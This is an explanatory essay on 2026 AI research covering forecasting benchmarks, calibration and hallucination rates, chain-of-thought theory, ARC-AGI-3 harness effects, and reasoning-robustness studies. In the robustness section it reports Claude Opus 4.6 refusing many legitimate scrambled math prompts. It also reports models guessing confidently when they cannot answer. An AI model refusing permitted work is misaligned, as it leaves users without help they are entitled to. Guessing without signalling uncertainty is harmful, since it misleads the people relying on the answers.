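In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the startup Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to combine them. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events.

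Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from July 2024 and that the superforecasters worked mostly alone, although they do better in teams that discuss and update forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) counts 39 superforecasters, with 521 database questions and only 57 platform questions settled so far. The superforecasters and the new systems answered entirely different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

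Tournaments run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoid this problem, because its team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, answers the same questions as the bots each season. In spring 2026 the bots and the Pros had 99 questions in common, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores since 2024. A score of zero would be a tie, and a score of −20 on a yes-or-no question means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did.

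| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The best individual forecasters are still human. In summer 2026, four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. The bot team in the table combines the ten best bots. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so adding weaker bots made the combined forecast worse.

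AI systems did even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. On 5 September 2026 they took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, though the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, according to Hindustan Times. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems are about level with elite forecasters and clearly ahead of the public.

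### Copying market prices

A model can't look up the answer to a question about the future, but it may still copy other people's forecasts. ForecastBench's main contest gives each entrant the prediction platform's own probability from about ten days earlier. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these probabilities and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. Because the platform's probabilities are usually accurate, a model can score well by copying them without making any judgement about the event.

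Dominus calculated how much copying the market price improves scores, using the scale 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which always saying 50% scores 50. On platform questions, ForecastBench's own test models had a median score of 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did clearly worse than the market, so most systems would have scored higher by copying the price more exactly.

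Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters, who also saw the market prices, scored 75.6. Copying a more recent market price on the day forecasts were due would have scored only 72.3. Both therefore probably improved on the market price, although one or two of the 527 entries could have scored this well by chance.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before a cut in September 2025, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, the market put it just above 90%, and the AI put it below 90%. One correct prediction doesn't show that 100% was the right probability, because a more confident forecaster scores better whenever the expected event happens.

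### Forecasts about policies

A government usually wants to know what will happen if it does something. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. If the city doesn't cut the budget, nobody can score the forecast. About a year before the article appeared in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts think models have improved but remain behind the best superforecasters. They would not guess whether models are better or worse than an average smart person.

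Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose voters tend to elect the opposition when the economy is already bad. A forecaster can correctly say that a recession is more likely if the opposition wins, but that doesn't mean the opposition's policies cause recessions. A system trained only on outcomes could learn the pattern and give bad advice about whom to vote for.

One remedy is to forecast every combination of the factors that might matter. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, too many for a team of people to forecast but manageable for software. At least one company does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. Unlike with a real country, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

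Forecasts of AI progress have been poor, even from people and systems that forecast other things well. In summer 2026 top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven math problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. An AI solution to the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the seven, gives that forecast a Brier penalty of 0.90. Well-calibrated forecasters should miss one in twenty such predictions, but these forecasters have underestimated AI year after year. Forecasting from how often things happened in the past may work badly when the pace of change is increasing.

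Long-range questions are harder to study because their answers take years to arrive. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI startup Mantic, told Hindustan Times that humans still have an edge in forecasting years ahead, but AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

### Calibration and guessing

The Brier score rewards calibration, but most tests of language models don't. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary grading teaches models to guess. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model that is 10% sure earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so guessing is the better strategy however unsure the model is. RLVR usually has the same flaw, since its verifier gives no reward for declining to answer.

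Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t and subtract t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, so a model that is only 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points by answering.

AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis, subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. It has 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics, which models answer without web search, as bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026) describes. What Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate is

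wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

A model can have a high hallucination rate and still answer most questions correctly. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, but had a hallucination rate of 86%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. That rate applies only to the 43% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so the model was wrong on about 37% of all questions and declined or answered partially on about 6%.

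By autumn the leading models differed widely. Artificial Analysis published these rates in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* in October and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* in November:

| Model | Guessed when it could not answer correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

A model can get a low rate by refusing to answer almost everything, so the rate needs to be paired with a measure of knowledge. Gemini 4 Carbon also had the best overall score, 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. The scale suggests that one wrong answer cancels one right one. If so, Carbon's rate and score imply that it was right on about 59% of the questions, wrong on 5% and declined most of the rest. When it answered, it was right about 93% of the time. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) takes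 the score as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable, which is too harsh if this reading of the scale is correct.

The closest human figures come from a different kind of task. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value of a quantity. The true value fell outside the range 43% of the time instead of 2%. People are overconfident about facts too, but the two tasks differ too much to tell whether a typical adult guesses more often than GPT-6.2 Astra.

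Models seem better calibrated when asked for a probability. Cassi told Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, that current models' forecasts are broadly well calibrated without later correction. A model with well-calibrated forecasts can still guess often. It may give a sensible 30% when asked how likely an answer is to be right, yet state the same answer without qualification when asked only for the answer.

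### Whether mathematics and code improve other reasoning

If practice on checkable problems improved reasoning in general, the lack of a verifier for other problems would matter much less. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those with large gains in mathematics had not improved much in other subjects. When they trained copies of a model with 14 billion weights on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning also improved performance on other kinds of task, while fine-tuning on written solutions often reduced it.

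Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models on six subjects. Results in mathematics, code and science improved even when the practice problems came from other subjects. Results on logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables improved mainly with practice on the same kind of problem. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining had covered the first three subjects much more thoroughly, so any practice helped bring out what the model had already learned. But all six subjects have checkable answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains extend to questions that require judgement.

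Forecasting gives a rough idea of how much longer reasoning helps on such questions. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same basic prompt on up to 327 questions and scored them against each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.9 points with a high reasoning setting and 6.2 without it, and GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6 and 6.5. Longer reasoning seems to have helped both models, but the margins of error overlap. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 6.8 with an improved prompt and came seventh. These differences are far smaller than those that reasoning training produced in competition mathematics.

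Longer reasoning can even make answers worse when the right response is to reject the question. BullshitBench consists of 100 plausible-sounding questions that make no sense, such as how a switch from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 objected to about 45% of them, but GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more inference compute, objected to only about 35%. Peter Gostev, who published the results, says that reasoning models often use the extra time to make sense of the question instead of challenging it.

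## Written steps, memory and tools during a task

A model can't answer some clear questions unless it writes out its reasoning. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass it can do a huge number of operations in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence. Writing out steps gets around this limit because each token leads to another pass.

### What one pass cannot do

Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups, and you have to work out where it ends up from a list of swaps, each between two cups. A person would follow the ball one swap at a time. A network that has to answer in a single pass can't do that if the list has more swaps than the network has layers, so it needs a shortcut.

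The model could work out the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2, of swaps 3 and 4 and so on, then combine those results in pairs until only one is left. Each round halves the number of items, so 1,024 swaps take ten rounds and about a million take 20. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, while the number of layers stays the same. Most computer scientists believe that no shortcut avoids this growth with five or more cups, although one does exist for three or four.

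A chain of thought makes the problem easy. The model writes down where the ball is after each swap, so each pass only has to look up the last position and the next swap.

The cups are an example of a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves to another depending on the next input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved what transformers can do with different amounts of writing. Another of their examples is the route problem, which amounts to finding out whether a map of one-way streets has a route from one point to another.

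| Written steps for a problem of n tokens | Roughly how many if n = 1,000 | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Can't follow every finite-state machine or solve the route problem |
| In proportion to log n | 10 | Little more, and still not the route problem |
| In proportion to n | 1,000 | Can follow any finite-state machine |
| In proportion to n² | 1 million | Can also solve the route problem |
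| Any fixed power of n | Millions, billions or more | Can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of n |

The limits in the first two rows depend on standard but unproved conjectures. Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps. A later survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), lists a result that, with the usual kind of attention, a transformer that takes so few steps stays within the same limits as one that takes none.

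The positive results show that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, by writing one step for each step the machine takes. The tokens record each change to the machine's memory, and attention finds the latest entry when the machine reads from memory. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can therefore run any program.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that further steps never stop adding power. Letting the number of steps grow as n^1.01 instead of n, for example, allows transformers to solve some problems they otherwise couldn't. The proof is by contradiction. By padding the input with blank symbols, Le and colleagues show that if this increase added nothing, going from n^1.01 to n^1.02 would add nothing either, and so on up to n^9. But older theorems imply that transformers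 can solve more problems with n^9 steps than with n.

These theorems show only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. The theorems also concern problems of unlimited length. A list of 1,000 swaps needs only ten rounds of pairing, and large models have dozens of layers, so the theorems don't rule out a correct immediate answer. Models may still fail to learn such shortcuts. Merrill and Sabharwal cite 2023 research in which GPT-4 did worse as problems required longer sequences of steps that depended on one another.

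### Blank tokens, loops and repeated attempts

The content of the written steps matters as well as their number. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that blank tokens let a transformer do more computation in parallel but not more operations in sequence. The transformer stays within the limits of a single pass, even if the number of blank tokens grows as a power of the input length.

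Many short attempts are no substitute either. If a model can only guess where the ball is, each immediate answer is right 20% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 of them is no more accurate. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues more generally that a long chain of thought can achieve as much as exponentially many short ones, using the route problem as an example.

An alternative to writing out steps is to run the same layers several times before producing a token. A looped transformer can carry out the rounds of pairing in the cup problem without writing anything, but this leaves no text that a person could check. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes proofs that a logarithmic number of loops is enough to follow any finite-state machine and to solve the route problem. It also cites work by Xu and Sato finding that, under certain assumptions, loops are more efficient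 for work that can proceed in parallel, while written steps have advantages for approximate counting and sampling.

The theorems about written steps assume that everything the model writes remains available to later passes. In a real system, the harness controls what remains, and tests with puzzle games have shown how much this matters.

### Games without instructions

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. People take about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version and five minutes for one from the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

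Pretraining on more text barely raised these scores. In March 2026, base models still did poorly on the first version, while reasoning models had improved rapidly since OpenAI's o1 and o3. This fits the theory that written steps add something a single pass lacks, although reasoning models also get more training. By November, GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

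ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 short video games that the foundation made for the test. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the player has unlimited time to think between moves, so quick reactions are no advantage. In one game, one key rotates a container and another pours paint, and the player has to work out that the aim is to copy a picture in the corner.

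Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

Here a is the number of actions the AI took, and h is the median number among the people who completed the level. If h is 10, an AI that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 40 scores about 6%. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and no game can score above 100%. A low score can therefore mean that a model solved a game using far more actions than people did, or that it never understood the game.

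To measure human performance on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls the games 100% solvable by humans, meaning only that at least two people finished each game, out of the ten or so who usually tried it. On the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, while only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The private games are harder. The typical adult would therefore score well below the 100% that headlines about the benchmark suggest.

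### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The table shows official results on the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models but doesn't publish. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The provider adapter also keeps the model's earlier reasoning.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
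| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, an account of the results the foundation released on 4 December. The foundation's own list doesn't name the harness used for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7% score, but it was presumably the adapter.

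In spring 2026 the foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes their errors. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined these actions to copy the picture. The models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Pong. GPT-5.5 concluded that a game about key combinations might be Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and wasted its moves on that theory.

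The foundation described these as failures of reasoning, but OpenAI later found that part of the confusion in a newer model came from the harness.

### Two settings and the same model

GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics and finish a Pokémon game but scored 7.8% on simple puzzles. This confused OpenAI, so its researchers looked at the model's attempts and found two causes.

One problem was that the harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. A setting called retained reasoning keeps the chain of thought from one move to the next.

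The other was how the harness handled long histories. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages. Since one screen has 4,096 cells, the kept history could hold about 40 screens at most, and a long game takes hundreds of moves. With compaction, the system summarises the old history and continues from the summary.

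OpenAI turned on both settings and reran the public games. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only about a sixth as many tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the official 7.8%, but the 7.8% comes from the harder semi-private games, so that comparison overstates the effect of the settings.

OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but Chollet largely accepted its argument. According to The Decoder, he considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer and the tester reports them with their cost, but he rejects harnesses built specifically for the benchmark.

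Both runs used the same weights, and the better run used far fewer tokens, so neither a stronger model nor more thinking can explain the gain. The model did better because it could build on what it had already worked out. GPT-6 Astra's results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also support this explanation. With the standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% at a low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the highest. With the adapter, it scored 98.0% and 98.6% at the same two settings. On the games it solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. Astra probably spent much of its reasoning under the standard harness on recovering earlier conclusions.

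The models themselves must have improved a great deal during 2026, because the best score under the standard harness alone rose from 0.5% to 81.2%. Better memory therefore can't account for the whole rise in scores that year.

Some harnesses add human knowledge of the games as well as memory. Researchers at Duke University designed one around three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but stayed at 0% on a different game. The foundation concluded that success with such a harness doesn't carry over to games its designers haven't seen. By contrast, developers made retained reasoning and compaction for general use, and these features helped on private games.

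### The notes Astra wrote for itself

Under the standard harness, a model's own notes are its main long-term memory. Astra wrote them in a shorthand that it made up as it played. In one game with coloured parts that grow and shrink, it planned its moves as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours, so the plan was to lengthen the colour 8 part to three units, shorten the colour 10 part to two, and then shorten the colour 8 part to one.

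Another note listed where to click for each effect, such as "rotate=(49,18)". In a game about carrying objects, Astra wrote down the turn number and its position, and that it was facing west and carrying nothing.

These notes work like writing down the ball's position after each swap. They reduce a screen of 4,096 cells to the few facts that affect the next move, so a later pass doesn't have to interpret the whole screen again. Choosing those facts is hard because the model must already have a good idea of the rules. Perfect memory would not have helped Opus 4.7 in the paint game if it had recorded every colour but not the purpose of the picture in the corner.

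Claude Opus 5 had already done something similar in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before.

### Whether Astra learned the games better than people

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median includes only people who completed the level, so the comparison is with typical successful players. Before the launch, the foundation had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI, even if AI learned to finish the games.

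Counting actions measures how much experience a player needs, but not how much thinking the player does. Astra could write thousands of tokens between moves. The human testers had 90 minutes for about nine games and earned $5 for each game they finished, no matter how many actions they took. Trying a key to see what happens takes a person almost no effort, so they had little reason to think hard before each move. Some of the gap may come from this difference in incentives, though the models weren't told about the scoring either.

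The testers also had no paper for notes, but they kept their memory between moves, whereas the standard harness in effect erases a model's memory after each move. The adapter therefore makes the comparison with people fairer, even though it gives the AI a better written record than the testers had.

A more serious doubt is that developers may have trained their models on similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier tests. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the correct code numbers for the colours, although the prompt didn't mention them or name the test. A developer could use a model to invent millions of similar puzzles, then check the solutions automatically and train on the successful ones.

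The same treatment suits games with a clear way to win, and 25 of them have been public since March. The private games' rules overlap little with those of the public games, so memorised solutions can't explain a score of 99.9%. Practice could still have taught the models useful habits, such as testing each key once at the start. People who play many video games have similar habits, and the foundation didn't exclude them. Such practice would make the result weaker evidence of general learning, but the models would still have had to discover the rules of each private game.

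The games are also much tidier than most of life. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and a new level appears as soon as the player succeeds. A manager who changes a team's working hours gets no such immediate sign of success and can't undo the change by pressing a key. ARC Prize itself says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world and that Astra's score doesn't make it AGI.

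Astra was also expensive. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The human testers received about $13 per attempt, plus $5 if they succeeded. According to Epoch AI, the price of a fixed level of performance falls 13-fold a year on average. At that rate, the same run would cost about $26 a game in September 2027. The foundation estimates that electricity equal to the energy a brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, though the price of running Astra covers much more than electricity.

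Much smaller systems have made progress too. The foundation's 2026 competition set strict limits on the compute entries could use. Tufa Labs won the games contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal. On ARC-AGI-2, the AI researcher Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, up from a winning score of 24% the year before, and three other teams also passed 85%. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release from Chen's team, says the system used open-source AI and had no internet access. These teams designed their systems for the tests, so the scores partly reflect the designers' own reasoning, but they suggest that a good method can replace a lot of compute on this kind of problem.

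Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It will test whether AI can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

### Programs and teams of agents

A model can also write a program to do some of the steps. In a separate experiment, the foundation let Astra run its own code while it played. One game was a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added the rules of combat, then a model of how the patrols moved. Another program compared the predicted state of the game with what appeared on the screen.

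Such programs can improve a plan because a computer can check thousands of possible routes exactly, which would take a huge number of tokens in a chain of thought. The model still has to get the rules right. If it misunderstands how the patrols move, the program will find a route that is correct only under the mistaken rules. A program that compares predictions with the screen may be the most useful, because it exposes that mistake. The human testers had no such programs, and by the standard of Burnell and colleagues, a fair comparison would require giving them the same tools.

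Code can also help with memory. Compaction loses details, and there is no way to tell in advance which ones will be needed. Faisal describes a system by Alexis Fox and co-authors that keeps a complete record of the model's inputs and actions and lets the model search it with code. It won first place in the competition for research papers.

Another way to deal with a limited context window is to divide the work among several agents, each with its own window. Symbolica AI built a system called Arcgentica for an early version of the games. A coordinating agent gives tasks to subagents, which explore the game and send back short written summaries. Because the coordinator reads summaries instead of playing, it can follow a long plan without filling its window with screens. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Arcgentica solved all three games that were public at the time. This is weak evidence of general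 ability, because Arcgentica's designers could study those games.

A team like this has more memory and can try several ideas at once, but it doesn't remove the need for long chains of dependent steps. The coordinator also has only the summaries to work from. If a subagent leaves out the picture in the corner as decoration, the coordinator can't find out what the picture is for unless it sends a subagent back to look.

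## Reasoning errors that remain in current systems

A better harness fixed much of what looked like poor reasoning in the ARC games, but researchers have documented many other errors in language models. Some are surprisingly basic for systems that prove theorems, such as subtracting a number irrelevant to the question. How much these errors matter in a comparison with people depends on whether an untrained adult would also make them and whether current models still do.

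### Three kinds of failure

Song and colleagues sort the failures in their survey into three types:

- Fundamental failures come from the way developers build and train language models, and they affect many different tasks.
- Limitations in particular domains affect a subject where people would expect a model to be competent.
- Robustness failures occur when a model answers one version of a question correctly and gets another version wrong, although the change should make no difference.

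The best-known fundamental failure is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" in training often can't infer "B is A". In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. The usual explanation is that next-token prediction only trains a model to predict later words from earlier ones. BERT, an older type of model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides, doesn't have the problem.

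People have a milder version of the reversal curse. For example, someone who has practised translating French words into English finds the other direction harder. Developers can reduce the curse by adding reversed sentences to the training text, but one study in the survey argues that scale alone can't remove it. The curse is more a failure of recall than of inference, since models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. A web search therefore avoids the problem.

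Language models can make mistakes about what other people believe. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman told GPT-3.5 about a bag that holds popcorn but is labeled "chocolate". The model correctly answered that someone who can't see inside will expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still answered that the person would expect chocolate, even though they could see the popcorn. An adult would be unlikely to make that mistake. Song and colleagues report that GPT-4o and o1-mini, both from 2024, can solve many of the standard tests but still fail after simple changes. They also report that even the best models they cover do significantly worse than people at following beliefs through a conversation.

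Reordering the facts in a problem is a simple test of robustness. Xinyun Chen and colleagues did this in 2024 with GPT-4 Turbo and three other models of the time. Accuracy on logic problems fell by over 30% in some cases when the facts no longer came in the order the solution used them. People also find such problems easier when the facts come in a helpful order.

Other failures in the survey have clearly shrunk. Older models often got the first digit of a long multiplication right but the last digit wrong, even though the last digit is much easier because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. Calculators and short programs made this error unimportant in practice. GPT-5.5 scored 98.5% without such tools on one multiplication test in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

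The survey is weak evidence that even the latest systems have major problems with reasoning, though Marcus treats it as proof in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*. Many of the studies tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or older models, and a survey designed to collect failures can't show how often they occur. Psychologists could fill a survey of the same length with human errors, such as neglecting base rates.

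### School problems with an irrelevant detail

The most influential robustness test uses GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of them into templates and made 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They called the new set GSM-Symbolic, and the 25 models they tested mostly did worse on it. They also tried adding irrelevant details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

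Adding an irrelevant detail to the problems lowered accuracy by up to 65%. A small Microsoft model had the largest drop, while o1-preview, the strongest model tested, lost about 17 percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

The part of the study that only changed names and numbers has not held up well. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated it with 20 of the original models. If a question is hard for a model, all fifty versions of it will probably be hard too, so they don't count as fifty independent tests. When the statistical analysis allowed for this, only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. For five of those eight, the effect disappeared under all four other prompt formats tested.

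They also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals. They measured this by adding the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in a question, so a problem with 12 and 340 scores 1.08 + 2.53 = 3.61. Allowing for larger numbers explained half of the remaining cases. Some models were evidently worse at arithmetic with large numbers, which is a different weakness from relying on memorised problems.

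This leaves the irrelevant detail, which Długosz and colleagues did not test. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 80 layers. They used a problem about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. They found four stages in the model's activity just before it gives an answer:

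1. By layer 22 the activity no longer contains names and objects such as Janet and the ducks, only the structure of the problem.
2. By layer 36 the model has a plan of which operations to carry out.
3. By layer 40 it has put the numbers into the plan.
4. By layer 80 it has calculated the answer.

To locate the plan, Qu and Gomes copied the model's activity on the question from one problem to another that differed by one operation. Copying it before layer 22 transferred the full effect on the answer. By layer 36, copying transferred only 21% of the effect, because the model had already taken its plan from the question.

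The irrelevant detail disrupts the planning stage. A small set of attention heads, which are separate units of the attention mechanism, responds to the detail. Some of these heads make the model more likely to use it in its plan, and others make it less likely. When Qu and Gomes strengthened the second group, the model solved about half of the problems it had failed, without any new training. So the model doesn't only match patterns, because it has a general procedure for solving word problems, but its reasoning is unreliable because an irrelevant detail can disrupt one step of that procedure.

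Newer models are much harder to distract. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) added irrelevant text to the same 100 school problems and tested models including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. Only the performance of GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, collapsed.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, changed only how the text of AIME problems looked, in 13 ways. For example, they reversed every word, or alternated the words of two problems and asked for the answer to one. Every prompt explained how to recover the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 lost little accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the altered prompts, perhaps because scrambled text resembles attempts to get round safety rules. These refusals make it less useful but don't show poor reasoning. Five open models with 7 to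 120 billion weights did far worse, losing up to 54% of their accuracy on average and all of it on some alterations. The limit of 32,000 tokens per answer may explain part of this loss, because unscrambling uses up tokens and an unfinished answer counted as wrong.

A lower score on an altered problem also doesn't prove that a model reused an old method. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) compared how six models solved hard competition problems, slightly altered versions, and versions altered so much that the original method no longer works. Qwen3-8B solved 94% of the slightly altered problems and 84% of the heavily altered ones. For all six models, solutions to the heavily altered problems differed more from solutions to the originals than solutions to the slightly altered problems did, whereas reusing the old method would have kept them similar. The models responded to the change but didn't always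 find the new solution.

Irrelevant numbers mislead children too. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told primary school pupils that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Of 97 pupils, 76 worked out an age from the numbers. Most adults wouldn't be misled by that question, and probably not by the one about the small kiwis, so the 2024 models had a weakness that typical adults mostly don't share. Training as a reasoning model seems to have removed most of that weakness.

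### Apple's puzzles

Another Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, June 2025), tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made as large as needed. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

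The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on small puzzles, but much better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds failed every time. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the correct procedure didn't help.

Alex Lawsen replied within days that problems with the test explained some of the failures. The models had to list every move, and some stopped and wrote that the list would be too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one. He also pointed out that the puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat with three seats. Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' failure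 to solve those versions as an error.

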